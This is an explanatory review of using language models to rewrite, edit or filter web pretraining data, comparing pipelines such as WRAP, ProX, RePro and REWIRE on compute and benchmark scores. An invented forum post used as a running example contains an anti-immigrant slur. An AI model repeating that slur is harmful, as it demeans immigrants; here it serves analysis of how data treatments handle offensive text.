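# Using language models to rewrite pretraining data, compared with filtering and reformatting

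## What can be done to a web document before a model trains on it?

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a large language model. The model learns to predict each next token, typically a word or a piece of a word (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*), in an enormous body of text. After pretraining, the model can only continue text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Before pretraining begins, developers can delete a document, clean it, or have another language model rewrite it.

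The open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) used a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion for Reflection AI's Beam model. Much pretraining text comes from the web. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007.

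Most of a web crawl is discarded before a model trains on it. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset drawn from twelve years of snapshots, removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. In *FLUX* (2026), which filtered part of a single 2025 snapshot, the language filter removed 81% of all tokens, and 8.8% remained after all the filters, before deduplication. The text that survives such steps still contains menus, boilerplate and gibberish. Penedo and colleagues note that training on such text can harm a model, possibly because people rarely use models for anything resembling it. Their dataset, FineWeb, shrank from about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering to 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after some further rules.

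However, discarding text can remove useful data. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots at once, one snapshot from 2013 lost about 90% of its text, and a model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the text that remained. Simple filter rules can also drop useful pages. In *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged the pages that common rules drop and rated between 31% and 65% of them, depending on the rule, as worth keeping.

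### The four treatments

| Treatment | Input | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A whole document | The same document, untouched, or nothing | Everything in the dropped documents, good parts included |
| Light editing | A whole document | The same wording, minus some lines, with characters, layout or grammar repaired | The deleted lines |
| Reformatting | A whole document | The same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia entry, questions and answers, or a table | The author's voice and ordering, and any detail the rewriter skips |
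| Value rewriting | A document with harmful or biased content | A less harmful version, or a version that explains why the content is harmful | The author's attitude as the author put it, and often the voice as well |

Filtering adds no words, and light editing adds very few. In reformatting and value rewriting a language model, the rewriter, produces new text.

In the system that Yu and colleagues built, a small model receives a web page with numbered lines and first lists the lines that hold menus, footers and similar material. It then chooses whether to keep, delete, edit or rewrite the page. Keeping, deleting and editing can at most remove lines or strings, so only rewriting can introduce wording that isn't the author's. Some editing systems can also add text. *UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an editing model that outputs a short program of commands, which ordinary software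 then executes. These commands can replace a string, insert a line or delete one.

The word "reformatting" has two meanings in this literature. Some writers use it or related words for cleaning. For example, one UltraX command is partly for correcting leftover web code and small formatting errors, which is light editing in the table's terms. Others use it for a change of genre. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes using a 72-billion-parameter model to rewrite a web page as a Wikipedia article as a simple "reformatting operation". From here on, "reformatting" means only a change of genre.

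### One forum post, treated four ways

Here is an invented post from a home-repair forum. Its useful fact is that copper and galvanised steel pipes need a dielectric union between them, a fitting that keeps the two metals electrically apart.

> if you join copper pipe strait onto galvanised steel the steel rust out real fast, you need a dielectric union in between. guy who did my house didnt know that, immigrants is all too lazy to learn the trade. *** PIPEPRO FITTINGS 20% OFF THIS WEEK CLICK HERE ***

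If a post contains plumbing advice, an insult and an advertisement, a filter can either keep the whole post, so the model trains on all three, or drop it and lose the advice.

Light editing might give this:

> If you join copper pipe straight onto galvanised steel, the steel rusts out real fast. You need a dielectric union in between. The guy who did my house didn't know that. Immigrants are all too lazy to learn the trade.

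Editing removed the advertisement but kept the insult and corrected its grammar. ReScraper's editing operation can only delete text, so it would not have corrected the grammar. A developer could also tell the editor to delete offensive sentences, but that would amount to toxicity filtering line by line.

Reformatting the post as an encyclopedia entry might give this:

Direct contact between copper and galvanised steel pipe causes rapid galvanic corrosion of the steel. Plumbers prevent this by fitting a dielectric union between the two.

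The rewrite left out the insult, although no one had asked for that, because it has no natural place in an encyclopedia entry on pipe joints. The rewrite also added the term "galvanic corrosion" and a claim about what plumbers do, neither of which was in the original post. The insult could just as easily have survived, since a model instructed to preserve every piece of information might have repeated the slur in more respectable language, for example by adding that some homeowners blame such faults on the work ethic of immigrant tradespeople.

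Value rewriting comes in two kinds. The milder kind keeps the story and drops the slur, so that the second sentence might end "didn't know that, so ask before you hire." The other kind keeps the remark in view and answers it:

> The poster then calls immigrants lazy. One plumber's mistake is no evidence about immigrants in general, and remarks like this make it harder for good tradespeople to find work.

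The last version adds a rebuttal to the insult, but it also removes the advertisement, corrects the spelling, changes the tone from a grumble to a lesson, and adds a new argument. If a model trained on millions of such rewrites behaves better than one trained on the originals, any of these changes could be the reason. This is the main difficulty in judging native alignment, the proposal to align a model by changing its pretraining data instead of relying on post-training alone. A fair test needs at least a comparison with a model trained on an equal number of tokens of value-neutral rewrites, in which the same rewriter improves the form but leaves the attitudes unchanged.

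Working pipelines mix the treatments further. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reused Korean pages that its filter had rejected. It stripped out captions, template advertisements and copyright notices, then had a model write new documents that preserved the central meaning, to improve coherence. It relied on the original filter, run again on the new documents, to exclude harmful or biased text.

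### How a classifier scores a document

At this scale, a small model selects which documents to keep. The usual example is the educational score used to build FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues first had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then fitted a linear regression on 410,000 of those pages to predict the grade from the page's embedding, a list of numbers that an existing model computes from the text. They used the remaining 50,000 pages to check the predictions. The regression needs little enough compute to run over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, although this still took 6,000 GPU hours. Documents with a rounded score of 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu.

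A page earns points one at a time under the grading prompt, as reproduced in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). It gets the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also carries advertising. It can earn the second even if the writing is disorganised or incoherent. For the third, it must suit educational use and introduce key concepts from school curricula. The forum post would probably get 1, perhaps 2, and so fall below the threshold. Yu and colleagues also use this score, sending a page to a rewriter when their grading model marks it for deletion but it scores at least 1.

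The score may reflect a document's style as well as its educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model rewrite 100,000 web documents in Wikipedia style, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions. The mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 to 7% of the documents crossed the threshold of 3. The model may also have changed some content, so the exact size of the style effect is uncertain, but the effect was positive in all 26 subject areas they examined. Which websites score well also depends on the classifier. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one that scores informativeness and found that only 368 web domains appeared in the top 1,000 of both.

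A toxicity classifier works the same way but is trained to detect a different property. The best known, Perspective API, was trained on online comments labelled by people, and it detects "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score is a probability between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that the classifier is more confident that the text is toxic, not that the text is nastier. Safety classifiers also detect other hazards, such as instructions for causing harm. Toxicity classifiers can disagree with classifiers that rate educational value. A rude but correct answer about plumbing could be flagged as toxic. A well-organised pamphlet of race science could be rated educational, and if it is polite it might also pass the toxicity test, since toxicity detectors rely heavily on swearwords and slurs.

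### Early toxicity filtering

Toxicity filtering has usually been the last cleaning step, after quality filtering and deduplication (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*). An early study, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), used the toxicity detector Perspective to estimate that 4.3% of the documents in the training corpus of OpenAI's GPT-2 were toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked some offensive sources. It also warned that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors, because such detectors overestimate toxicity in African American English.

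C4, a widely used corpus built from 2019 web data, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version rebuilt without this filter. The filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are estimates, since a statistical model assigned the dialects, and they describe the language of the documents rather than who wrote them. Only about 31% of a sample of the removed pages fell into largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

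Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how classifier-based filtering of training data affects the model. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest setting kept 22% of the documents. The unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 44% of harmless prompts, compared with 17% for the most heavily filtered model. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. However, the filtered models became worse at predicting text. Their predictions worsened more for actor biographies of women than of men, for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and for tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English. A toxicity detector that used the most heavily filtered model's internal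 representations also became slightly less accurate. Deleting documents removes examples a model might need to recognise abuse, which is one reason to consider rewriting them instead.

### More capable or better behaved

"Better data" can refer to two claims that need different tests. One is that the data makes the model more capable, which researchers check with exams and prediction tasks. For example, in 1.7-billion-parameter models, FineWeb-Edu's educational filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. These scores don't measure how readily the model would repeat the remark about immigrants.

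The other claim is that the model behaves better, meaning it produces less abuse, shows less bias or complies with fewer harmful requests. Welbl and colleagues tested both claims. Their most heavily filtered model was the least toxic of those they changed only by filtering the training data, but its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. So a gain on one kind of test isn't evidence of a gain on the other, and most studies of rewriting have run only one kind.

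## How does a language model rewrite a corpus?

Developers built the WRAP, ProX and RePro pipelines to train more capable models on web text that a language model has revised. Native alignment would also need source text, an instruction, a model to carry it out, a check on the output, and usually some original text to train on beside the rewrites. The pipelines differ mainly in how freely the model can write. WRAP's model composes new text from a short prompt. ProX's model can do little except delete text. RePro's model also composes new text, but it is first trained with a reward for staying close to the source.

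### WRAP: prompting a ready-made model

Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, or WRAP, is the oldest of the three and a common baseline for later work. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, applied it to C4, the web corpus with the obscenity word list. They limited each passage to 300 tokens, because the rewriter often lost information when it rephrased longer ones. The rewriter was Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, and they trained it no further. They wrote prompts for four styles:

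- Easy: a paraphrase in very simple sentences that a toddler would understand.
- Medium: a paraphrase in high-quality English like Wikipedia's.
- Hard: a terse paraphrase for scholars, with rare words in place of simple ones.
- Question and answer: the passage turned into a series of questions, each followed by its answer.

Under the last prompt, the model turned a news sentence about a share that rose $2.11 to close at $21.51 into question-and-answer pairs about the closing price and the size of the rise. Only this style is clearly reformatting. The easy and hard styles mostly change the reading level, and the Wikipedia style is somewhere between reformatting and changing the reading level. None of the four prompts includes a warning against adding information.

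The output check was a script that removed opening remarks such as "Here's a paraphrase", which chat models often add. It searched the first sentence for phrases of this kind and cut everything before the colon or blank line that followed. If it found such a phrase but nowhere to cut, it discarded the rewrite. On manual inspection, fewer than 0.1% of the remaining rewrites still began with such a remark.

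The pipeline did not compare each rewrite with its source. Maini and colleagues used embeddings to compare about 1,000 sampled pairs, and found the rewrites closer in meaning to their sources than several baseline pairs, such as two random C4 documents, were to each other. They concluded that the rewrites add no information, but one of the samples they printed does. Its source is a turkey burger recipe that breaks off once the spices are in the meat, and the rewrite adds instructions to cook the burgers for five minutes a side in the skillet and two or three more under the broiler. Adding a cooking time would barely change an embedding of the whole passage.

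They trained the model on equal parts rewritten and original text, because rewrites are clean and a model trained only on them might cope badly with users' typos. Leaving out the original text sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on many kinds of writing.

The main result is that a model trained on a mix of C4 and its rewrites needed only about a third of the training compute to match one trained on C4 alone. In the largest runs, models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With 85 billion tokens of C4 and rewrites of the same text, average accuracy was 49.4% on eight general tasks and 45.5% on five specialised ones. With the same C4 text alone, it was 47.4% and 43.1%, and doubling the amount of C4 barely changed either figure. Maini and colleagues report different improvements in perplexity in their two abstracts. The preprint's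 abstract gives an average of more than 10% across a varied collection of text, while the published version's gives more than 50%, which agrees with the body of the preprint.

The style of rewrite also mattered. In shorter runs with 35 billion tokens of C4, adding Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the general average only from 46.2% to 46.7%, while adding question-and-answer rewrites raised it to 48.4%.

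Rewriting gives a model more varied text, but methods that need less compute can do that too, so Maini and colleagues tested two of them, swapping words for synonyms and deleting words at random. They trained 350-million-parameter models for 15 billion tokens on a pool of 1.5 billion, so without variation a model would see each text about ten times. Both methods gave much worse perplexity than a mix of C4 and Wikipedia-style rewrites, so variation alone doesn't explain WRAP's gain. The test doesn't identify the cause, though, because synonym swaps and random deletions damage a text while varying it, whereas Mistral's rewrites are also cleaner and better written.

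The largest gain on a single task was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Accuracy was 34.1% with 85 billion tokens of C4, 40.6% with the mix and 44.0% with rewrites alone. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have corrected misconceptions as it rephrased. If so, a model instructed only on style also changed what the text claimed, and it could change attitudes in the same way. In their conclusion, they also propose, but did not test, building fairness and other desirable attributes directly into rewritten data as another way of aligning models with human values.

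### ProX: editing by generated programs

*Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach and let the model write almost none of the text itself. In its system, ProX, a small model writes short editing programs, which ordinary code then runs. UltraX works the same way, but ProX has fewer commands and none for inserting a line.

In the first stage, one model reads the whole document and outputs either `drop_doc` or `keep_doc`. Software then splits the kept documents into chunks of up to about 1,500 words, and in the second stage another model reads each chunk with its lines numbered. It can output `keep_chunk` to leave the chunk unchanged, `remove_lines` with the numbers of the first and last lines to delete, or `normalize` with a string to find and its replacement.

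For one university staff page, the program kept the document, removed the first six lines, and deleted a page index and most of a web link. It could also delete the PipePro advertisement from the forum post about copper pipe. The insult would stay unless the model had learned to treat insults as noise, but its training examples covered only menus, links, buttons and footers.

A much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, produced those examples. It scored about 51,000 documents for educational value and cleanness of format. A document counted as worth keeping if its educational score was at least 3, or if that score was 2 and its format score was at least 4. The model then wrote example programs for about 57,000 chunks. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned small models on these examples, the smallest with 0.3 billion parameters. They also tried a 405-billion-parameter model with a single prompt covering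 every kind of noise, but it removed too much text and often left documents less coherent.

ProX is cheap because its outputs are short. The compute for running a language model is roughly

2 × parameters × (tokens read + tokens written).

A rewriter writes about as many tokens as it reads, while a ProX program for a chunk of ordinary web text averages 3.7 commands, regardless of the chunk's length. Reading is also faster than writing, because a model can process a whole input at once but must produce its output one token at a time. With a model of 0.7 billion parameters, both ProX stages together took about 192 A100-hours for 60 billion tokens. Mistral-7B wrote about 3 million tokens per A100-hour in the WRAP experiments, and at that rate 60 billion tokens would take 20,000 A100-hours.

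The design also makes it very hard for the model to add invented text. Commands that drop documents or remove lines can't add words. Only `normalize` could, because it accepts a replacement string, but in every example that Zhou and colleagues print, the string is empty and the command only deletes text. When the model does make something up, the error is usually harmless. In one failure, it tried to delete a nonexistent link that resembled those in a reference list, so the command matched nothing in the text. Such failures, together with empty or endlessly repeated programs, affected 0.04% of outputs in the document stage and 0.36% in the chunk stage. These rates do not include programs that ran properly but deleted something useful.

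ProX mostly filters a corpus. In one experiment, the document stage cut 62.5 billion tokens to 19.0 billion, and the chunk stage trimmed those to 16.0 billion. The light editing still had a clear effect. Models of 0.7 billion parameters, all trained for about 26 billion tokens, averaged 42.1% on ten tasks with the raw text, 43.5% after the document stage and 44.6% after both. Zhou and colleagues did not mix any untreated text back in, so the last model was trained on its 16 billion tokens between one and two times.

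### RePro: training the rewriter to be faithful

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) still lets the rewriter rephrase but trains it to preserve the source's content. The rewriter starts as one of two small instruction-following models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters or Qwen3 with 4 billion. The source is 72 billion tokens from a web corpus that had gone through rule-based filtering and deduplication but no quality classifier. The rewriter's instruction, much longer than WRAP's, is to delete menus, footers and unrelated links, keep everything informative, preserve the structure, and add no explanations, assumptions or claims.

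Yu and Xiong then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The score for a rewrite is

reward = 3 × quality gain + meaning + structure + length.

- **Quality gain** is the rewrite's quality score minus the source's. Both scores come from DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rates text out of 5.
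- **Meaning** is 1 if the rewrite's BERTScore against the source is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. BERTScore matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities.
- **Structure** is 1 if a language model judges that the rewrite has the same form as the source, so that a list stays a list and plain paragraphs stay plain paragraphs. Otherwise it is 0.
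- **Length** is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the source, and 0 otherwise.

The following calculation uses invented numbers for two rewrites of the forum post. Rewrite A removes the advertisement, corrects the grammar and keeps everything the poster said, including the insult. Rewrite B is a plumbing guide with headings and safety warnings that the poster never gave.

| | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
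|---|---|---|
| Quality score (source: 2) | 4 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Same structure | Yes | No |
| Length relative to source | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| Reward | 3 × 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 3 × 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6 |

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, does not use these rewards directly. For each source, the rewriter produces eight candidates, and each candidate's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

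Suppose five of the other six candidates get a reward of 6 and the sixth gets 3. The mean of all eight rewards is then 6 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Rewrite A has an advantage of (9 − 6) ÷ 1.5 = 2, so training makes rewrites like it more likely. Rewrite B has an advantage of 0. The candidate with a reward of 3 has an advantage of −2, so training makes rewrites like it less likely. Two other terms keep each update small and keep the rewriter close to the model it started from.

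Some unfaithful rewrites can score well with these weights. One extra point of quality adds as much to the score as all three faithfulness terms together, so Rewrite B would have tied with Rewrite A if DataMan had given it a 5. The faithfulness terms are pass-or-fail, so a BERTScore of 0.66 counts as much as one of 0.95. The length term has no lower limit, so only the meaning term clearly discourages omissions.

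In practice, though, the terms worked together. Average BERTScore was 0.75 after training, compared with 0.69 when Yu and Xiong only prompted the same 4-billion-parameter model, and the share of documents with the top quality score rose from 20% to 60%. When they removed the faithfulness terms, quality rose quickly early in training while the other three measures fell. When they replaced DataMan with a simple text classifier as the quality judge, the rewriter learned to adopt an academic tone that earned high scores.

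A rewriter like this is a good candidate for producing value-neutral rewrites, since its instruction and most of its reward terms favour leaving the content unchanged. But DataMan rates texts partly on sensitivity. If offensive text scores lower on that criterion, training could reward the rewriter for removing insults it was not instructed to remove.

#### The faithfulness audit

Yu and Xiong also tested faithfulness with a measure that was not part of the reward. They identified the key points in 30,000 original documents and checked whether the rewrites supported, omitted or contradicted each one. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer key points than rewrites from methods that only prompt a model, including WRAP.

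The audit checks only whether the source's key points appear in the rewrite, so it can't detect additions. In one printed example, the source is a scrap of celebrity news in which Kate Upton "represents Elle September for 2013". The rewrite calls her "renowned" and puts her on the magazine's cover. Neither detail is in the source, but the audit would find no key points missing. In another example, an anonymous answer to a programming question begins "i THINK", and the rewrite gives the same answer without the doubt.

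#### Effects on capability

Before training any models on the rewrites, Yu and Xiong ran a quality classifier over both the source pool and the rewrites and kept the best 7.2 billion tokens from each, giving an equal mix of original and rewritten text. Almost two-thirds of the rewrites that passed came from documents that had failed the filter in their original form. For the largest models, they doubled all these amounts.

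The researchers scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score. All models of the same size trained for the same number of tokens.

| Training data | 400M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered original text only | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| Original text and WRAP rewrites | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Original text and ProX edits | 0.196 | 0.290 | 0.357 |
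| Original text and RePro rewrites (1B rewriter) | 0.217 | 0.297 | 0.367 |
| Original text and RePro rewrites (4B rewriter) | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.363 |

RePro did best at every model size, but its relative gain over original text shrank from 14.5% in the smallest model to at most 4.7% in the middle one and 3.7% in the largest. Training the largest model for 50% longer raised its gain to 4.7%. RePro's lead over WRAP may be somewhat overstated, because WRAP was run with the Wikipedia-style prompt, which had done worse than the question-and-answer prompt in WRAP's own tests. The RePro pipeline was also run only once at each setting. However, repeating the original-text baseline at the smallest size with three random samples of data changed its score by less than 0.001, so chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain the gains there.

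Rewarding faithfulness seems to have improved capability too. The smallest model scored 0.217 when the 4-billion-parameter rewriter was trained with all four reward terms, 0.195 when it was trained without the faithfulness terms, and 0.198 when it was only prompted.

### What rewriting costs

The compute needed to rewrite a corpus depends heavily on the size of the rewriting model. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared their own rewritten dataset, FinePhrase, with REWIRE, a pipeline that uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. REWIRE produced about 1.1 million tokens per GPU-hour, while FinePhrase, which used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, produced about 33 million. At those rates, producing a trillion tokens on 1,000 GPUs would take about 38 days with the larger model and about 30 hours with the smaller one.

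The table compares these rates with those of the other pipelines. Some developers count the tokens their model writes, and others count the tokens of source text it processes. The two counts are similar for a rewriter, but only the second makes sense for ProX.

| Pipeline | Model size | GPU | Tokens per GPU-hour | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REWIRE | 70B | H100 | 1.1 million | Written |
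| WRAP, run by Maini and colleagues | 7B | A100 | 3 million | Written |
| WRAP, run by Yu and Xiong | 7B | H100 | 34 million | Source |
| FinePhrase | 1.7B | H100 | 33 million | Written |
| RePro | 1B | H100 | 103 million | Source |
| ProX | 0.7B | A100 | 313 million | Source |

The differences have other causes besides model size. The two WRAP rows are for models of the same family and size, yet they differ by more than a factor of ten, presumably because of newer GPUs and faster software. FinePhrase used speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. REWIRE's prompt makes the model write out a plan before each rewrite, and those tokens take as much compute as any others. Small models seem to be good enough for most rewriting, since Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from rewriters above about a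 billion parameters.

Reported training speed-ups usually exclude the compute used for rewriting. Maini and colleagues estimate that generating WRAP's 85 billion rewritten tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours, and that training one 1.3-billion-parameter model takes about 6,000. The training speed they report implies nearly 11,000, but by either figure the rewriting used more compute than the training it was meant to shorten. They argue that rewriting is worthwhile for larger models, and that developers can reuse the rewrites for many models and produce them on idle GPUs.

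Yu and Xiong accounted for the compute spent on rewriting by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on original text alone for 115 billion tokens instead of 29 billion. The extra training used as much compute as RePro spends on rewriting. The model scored 0.279, against 0.297 with RePro. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the longer training used a larger and therefore less selective set of documents, and the model scored lower than one trained on original text for a quarter as long, which scored 0.286.

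A test of native alignment could use 10 billion tokens of value rewrites and 10 billion tokens of value-neutral rewrites. Generating both sets would take about 600 GPU-hours at FinePhrase's rate and about 18,000 at REWIRE's.

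## Does rewriting beat filtering on capability tests?

Rewriting takes far more compute than filtering, so it is worth doing only if the resulting models are better. So far, models trained only on rewrites have usually done worse than models trained on well-filtered originals. Models trained on a mix of the two have usually done better than models trained on filtered text alone, especially when developers are short of good text and would otherwise train on it several times. The scores in this section measure capability, not the models' values.

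### REWIRE: rewriting what filters discard

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) designed REWIRE to recover documents that quality filters throw away. They started from web text that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. For the baseline, they scored this text with fastText, a small, fast text classifier, and kept the top-scoring 10%. For REWIRE, they had Llama 3.3 rewrite every document, used a second fastText classifier to select the top-scoring 10% of the rewrites, and trained on both selections. About 82% of the selected rewrites came from documents that the baseline filter had discarded.

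The prompt presents each web page as a draft that an AI assistant wrote for some task. The model must infer the task, take on the role of the expert best suited to it, and write a plan, questioning its assumptions along the way. It then writes an improved response, which must keep the draft's helpful details, leave out noise and digressions, be at least as long as the draft, and have "more coherent and in-depth reasoning".

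This instruction invites additions, which RePro's forbids. In one printed example, the source is machine-generated gibberish with the search phrase "insert excel into onenote" scattered through it. Llama rewrote it as a clear guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into OneNote. The source explains none of them, so Llama added the explanations.

The table gives average scores on the same 22 tasks and 0-to-1 scale as RePro's results. One point is 0.01.

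| Training data | 1B model, 28.8B tokens | 3B model, 55.9B tokens | 7B model, 138B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of originals | 0.289 | 0.362 | 0.420 |
| Best 10% of rewrites | 0.270 | 0.317 | Not reported |
| Both | 0.299 | 0.375 | 0.445 |
| Best 10% of originals from a pool twice as large | 0.294 | 0.369 | 0.425 |

Adding rewrites to the filtered originals raised scores by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points. The 1.3-point gain, for the 3B model, depended on the mix. The model scored 0.375 when originals made up 60% of the mix, but only 0.364, a gain of 0.2 points, with equal parts of originals and rewrites.

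The last row of the table tests whether the gain came merely from having more distinct text. At each size, the training run was four times as long as the best 10% of originals, so the baseline model saw every document about four times. Adding an equal amount of rewrites halved the repetition. Starting with twice as much web text and filtering it just as strictly also halved it, but models trained that way scored 0.5 to 2.0 points lower than those trained on the mix of originals and rewrites. Models trained on the best 20% of the original pool did no better, scoring 0.282 at 1B and 0.363 at 3B.

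The gain on MMLU was much larger. The 7B model scored 45% with the mix, compared with 33% with filtered originals and 36% with the doubled pool. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the 7B model for twice as long, the mix still beat filtered originals on the 22 tasks, 0.479 to 0.456, but its lead over the doubled pool shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5.

These comparisons match training compute but don't count the compute used for rewriting. By Nguyen and colleagues' figures, generating the roughly 400 billion tokens of rewrites for their experiments took about 350,000 GPU-hours. Unlike the filtered originals, the rewrites also carry knowledge from a 70-billion-parameter model. The result therefore shows that a strong rewriter can extend a limited supply of good text, but not that better wording caused the improvement.

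### Several treatments on the same pool

#### DataOrchestra

Nguyen and colleagues compared rewriting mainly with filtering. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also included light editing. It treated 40 billion tokens from RedPajama-V2, a large public web corpus, in five ways: with hand-written rules, ProX, RePro, REWIRE's approach, and its own system.

In DataOrchestra, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called the orchestrator reads a chunk of up to 1,024 tokens and decides whether to drop it, leave it alone or clean it. Cleaning takes up to three steps. A small model deletes junk lines, a 4-billion-parameter model repairs broken tables, grammar and layout, and the same model adds explanations to text that is rich in knowledge. The orchestrator gives the 4-billion-parameter model instructions specific to each chunk, such as which table to fix. It drops or leaves alone about 35%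 of chunks.

The scores are average accuracy on 11 tasks, in percent.

| Treatment | 0.5B model, 20B tokens | 1.5B model, 20B tokens | 7B model, 30B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 39.9 | 44.8 |
| Rules | 38.8 | 40.7 | 45.4 |
| ProX | 39.1 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| RePro | 37.8 | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| REWIRE's approach | 38.3 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| DataOrchestra | 40.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 |

Rewriting everything did worse than applying hand-written rules at every model size, and RePro did worse than no treatment at all with the two larger models. But the models here trained only on unfiltered rewrites, while the published RePro and REWIRE pipelines filter their rewrites and mix them with filtered originals. Huang and colleagues also replaced REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter rewriter with a 4-billion-parameter one, to match the rewriter in their own system.

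Another experiment with the 0.5B model used equal parts rewritten and original text. When a classifier chose the best of each, both RePro and REWIRE scored higher than ProX. When the texts were chosen at random, the results were less reliable, and REWIRE scored near or below untreated text. So the low scores in the table are probably due more to the lack of filtering and original text than to the rewriting itself.

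The averages also combine gains on some tests with losses on others. At 7B, REWIRE's approach raised accuracy on the harder ARC science questions from 27.8% to 32.1% but lowered it from 52.6% to 46.3% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. Huang and colleagues suggest that rewriting makes knowledge more explicit but removes some of the variety of natural prose.

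Filtering alone provides much of DataOrchestra's advantage. At 0.5B, the full system gained 2.4 points over untreated text. Just dropping worthless chunks gained 1.3 points, with about a fifteenth of the compute. Deleting junk lines from the remaining chunks added 0.2. Repairing all the remaining text then lowered the score by 0.9, and adding explanations raised it by 1.4. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, faithful repair hurt performance unless they mixed in original text, while adding content helped.

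#### ReScraper

ReScraper uses a model that chooses whether to keep, delete, edit or rewrite each page. Yu and colleagues compared ReScraper with a different set of methods, seven in all, on 18 million Common Crawl pages. The scores are again on the 22-task scale from 0 to 1, and the three sizes of model were trained on 8.2, 28.8 and 55.9 billion tokens.

| Treatment | Tokens left | 400M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
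|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7B | 0.133 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| C4's rules | 5.1B | 0.137 | 0.214 | 0.241 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0B | 0.126 | 0.253 | 0.301 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.2B | 0.147 | 0.230 | 0.279 |
| ProX, editing stage only | 11.8B | 0.143 | 0.234 | 0.297 |
| UltraX | 10.8B | 0.139 | 0.262 | 0.306 |
| DataOrchestra | 13.6B | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.307 |
| ReScraper | 7.4B | 0.153 | 0.273 | 0.318 |

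ReScraper came first at every model size. DataOrchestra no longer clearly beat line editing, because UltraX, a line-editing method, did better at 1.4B and almost as well at 2.8B. The best set of rules also changed with model size. Some of ReScraper's lead comes from taking the whole page as input rather than from better cleaning. The other methods receive text from a standard scraper, which sometimes drops a list or extracts a sidebar instead of the article.

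Rewriting removed few tokens, but leaving it out lowered the 1.4B model's score almost as much as leaving out page deletion. On a sample of pages, extracting the main content removed 58% of the tokens, deleting pages removed another 6% of the original total, and editing and rewriting each removed about 1%. When Yu and colleagues left out rewriting, the model's score fell from 0.273 to 0.252. It fell to 0.250 without deletion and only to 0.267 without editing.

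The 1% figure understates rewriting's contribution because it measures only how much shorter the pages became. Removing rewriting shrank the corpus from 7.44 billion tokens to 6.62 billion, so rewritten pages supplied about 11% of the final text. The scores of five runs of the 400M model with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.004, so the drop in the score is too large to be chance if larger models vary no more than small ones.

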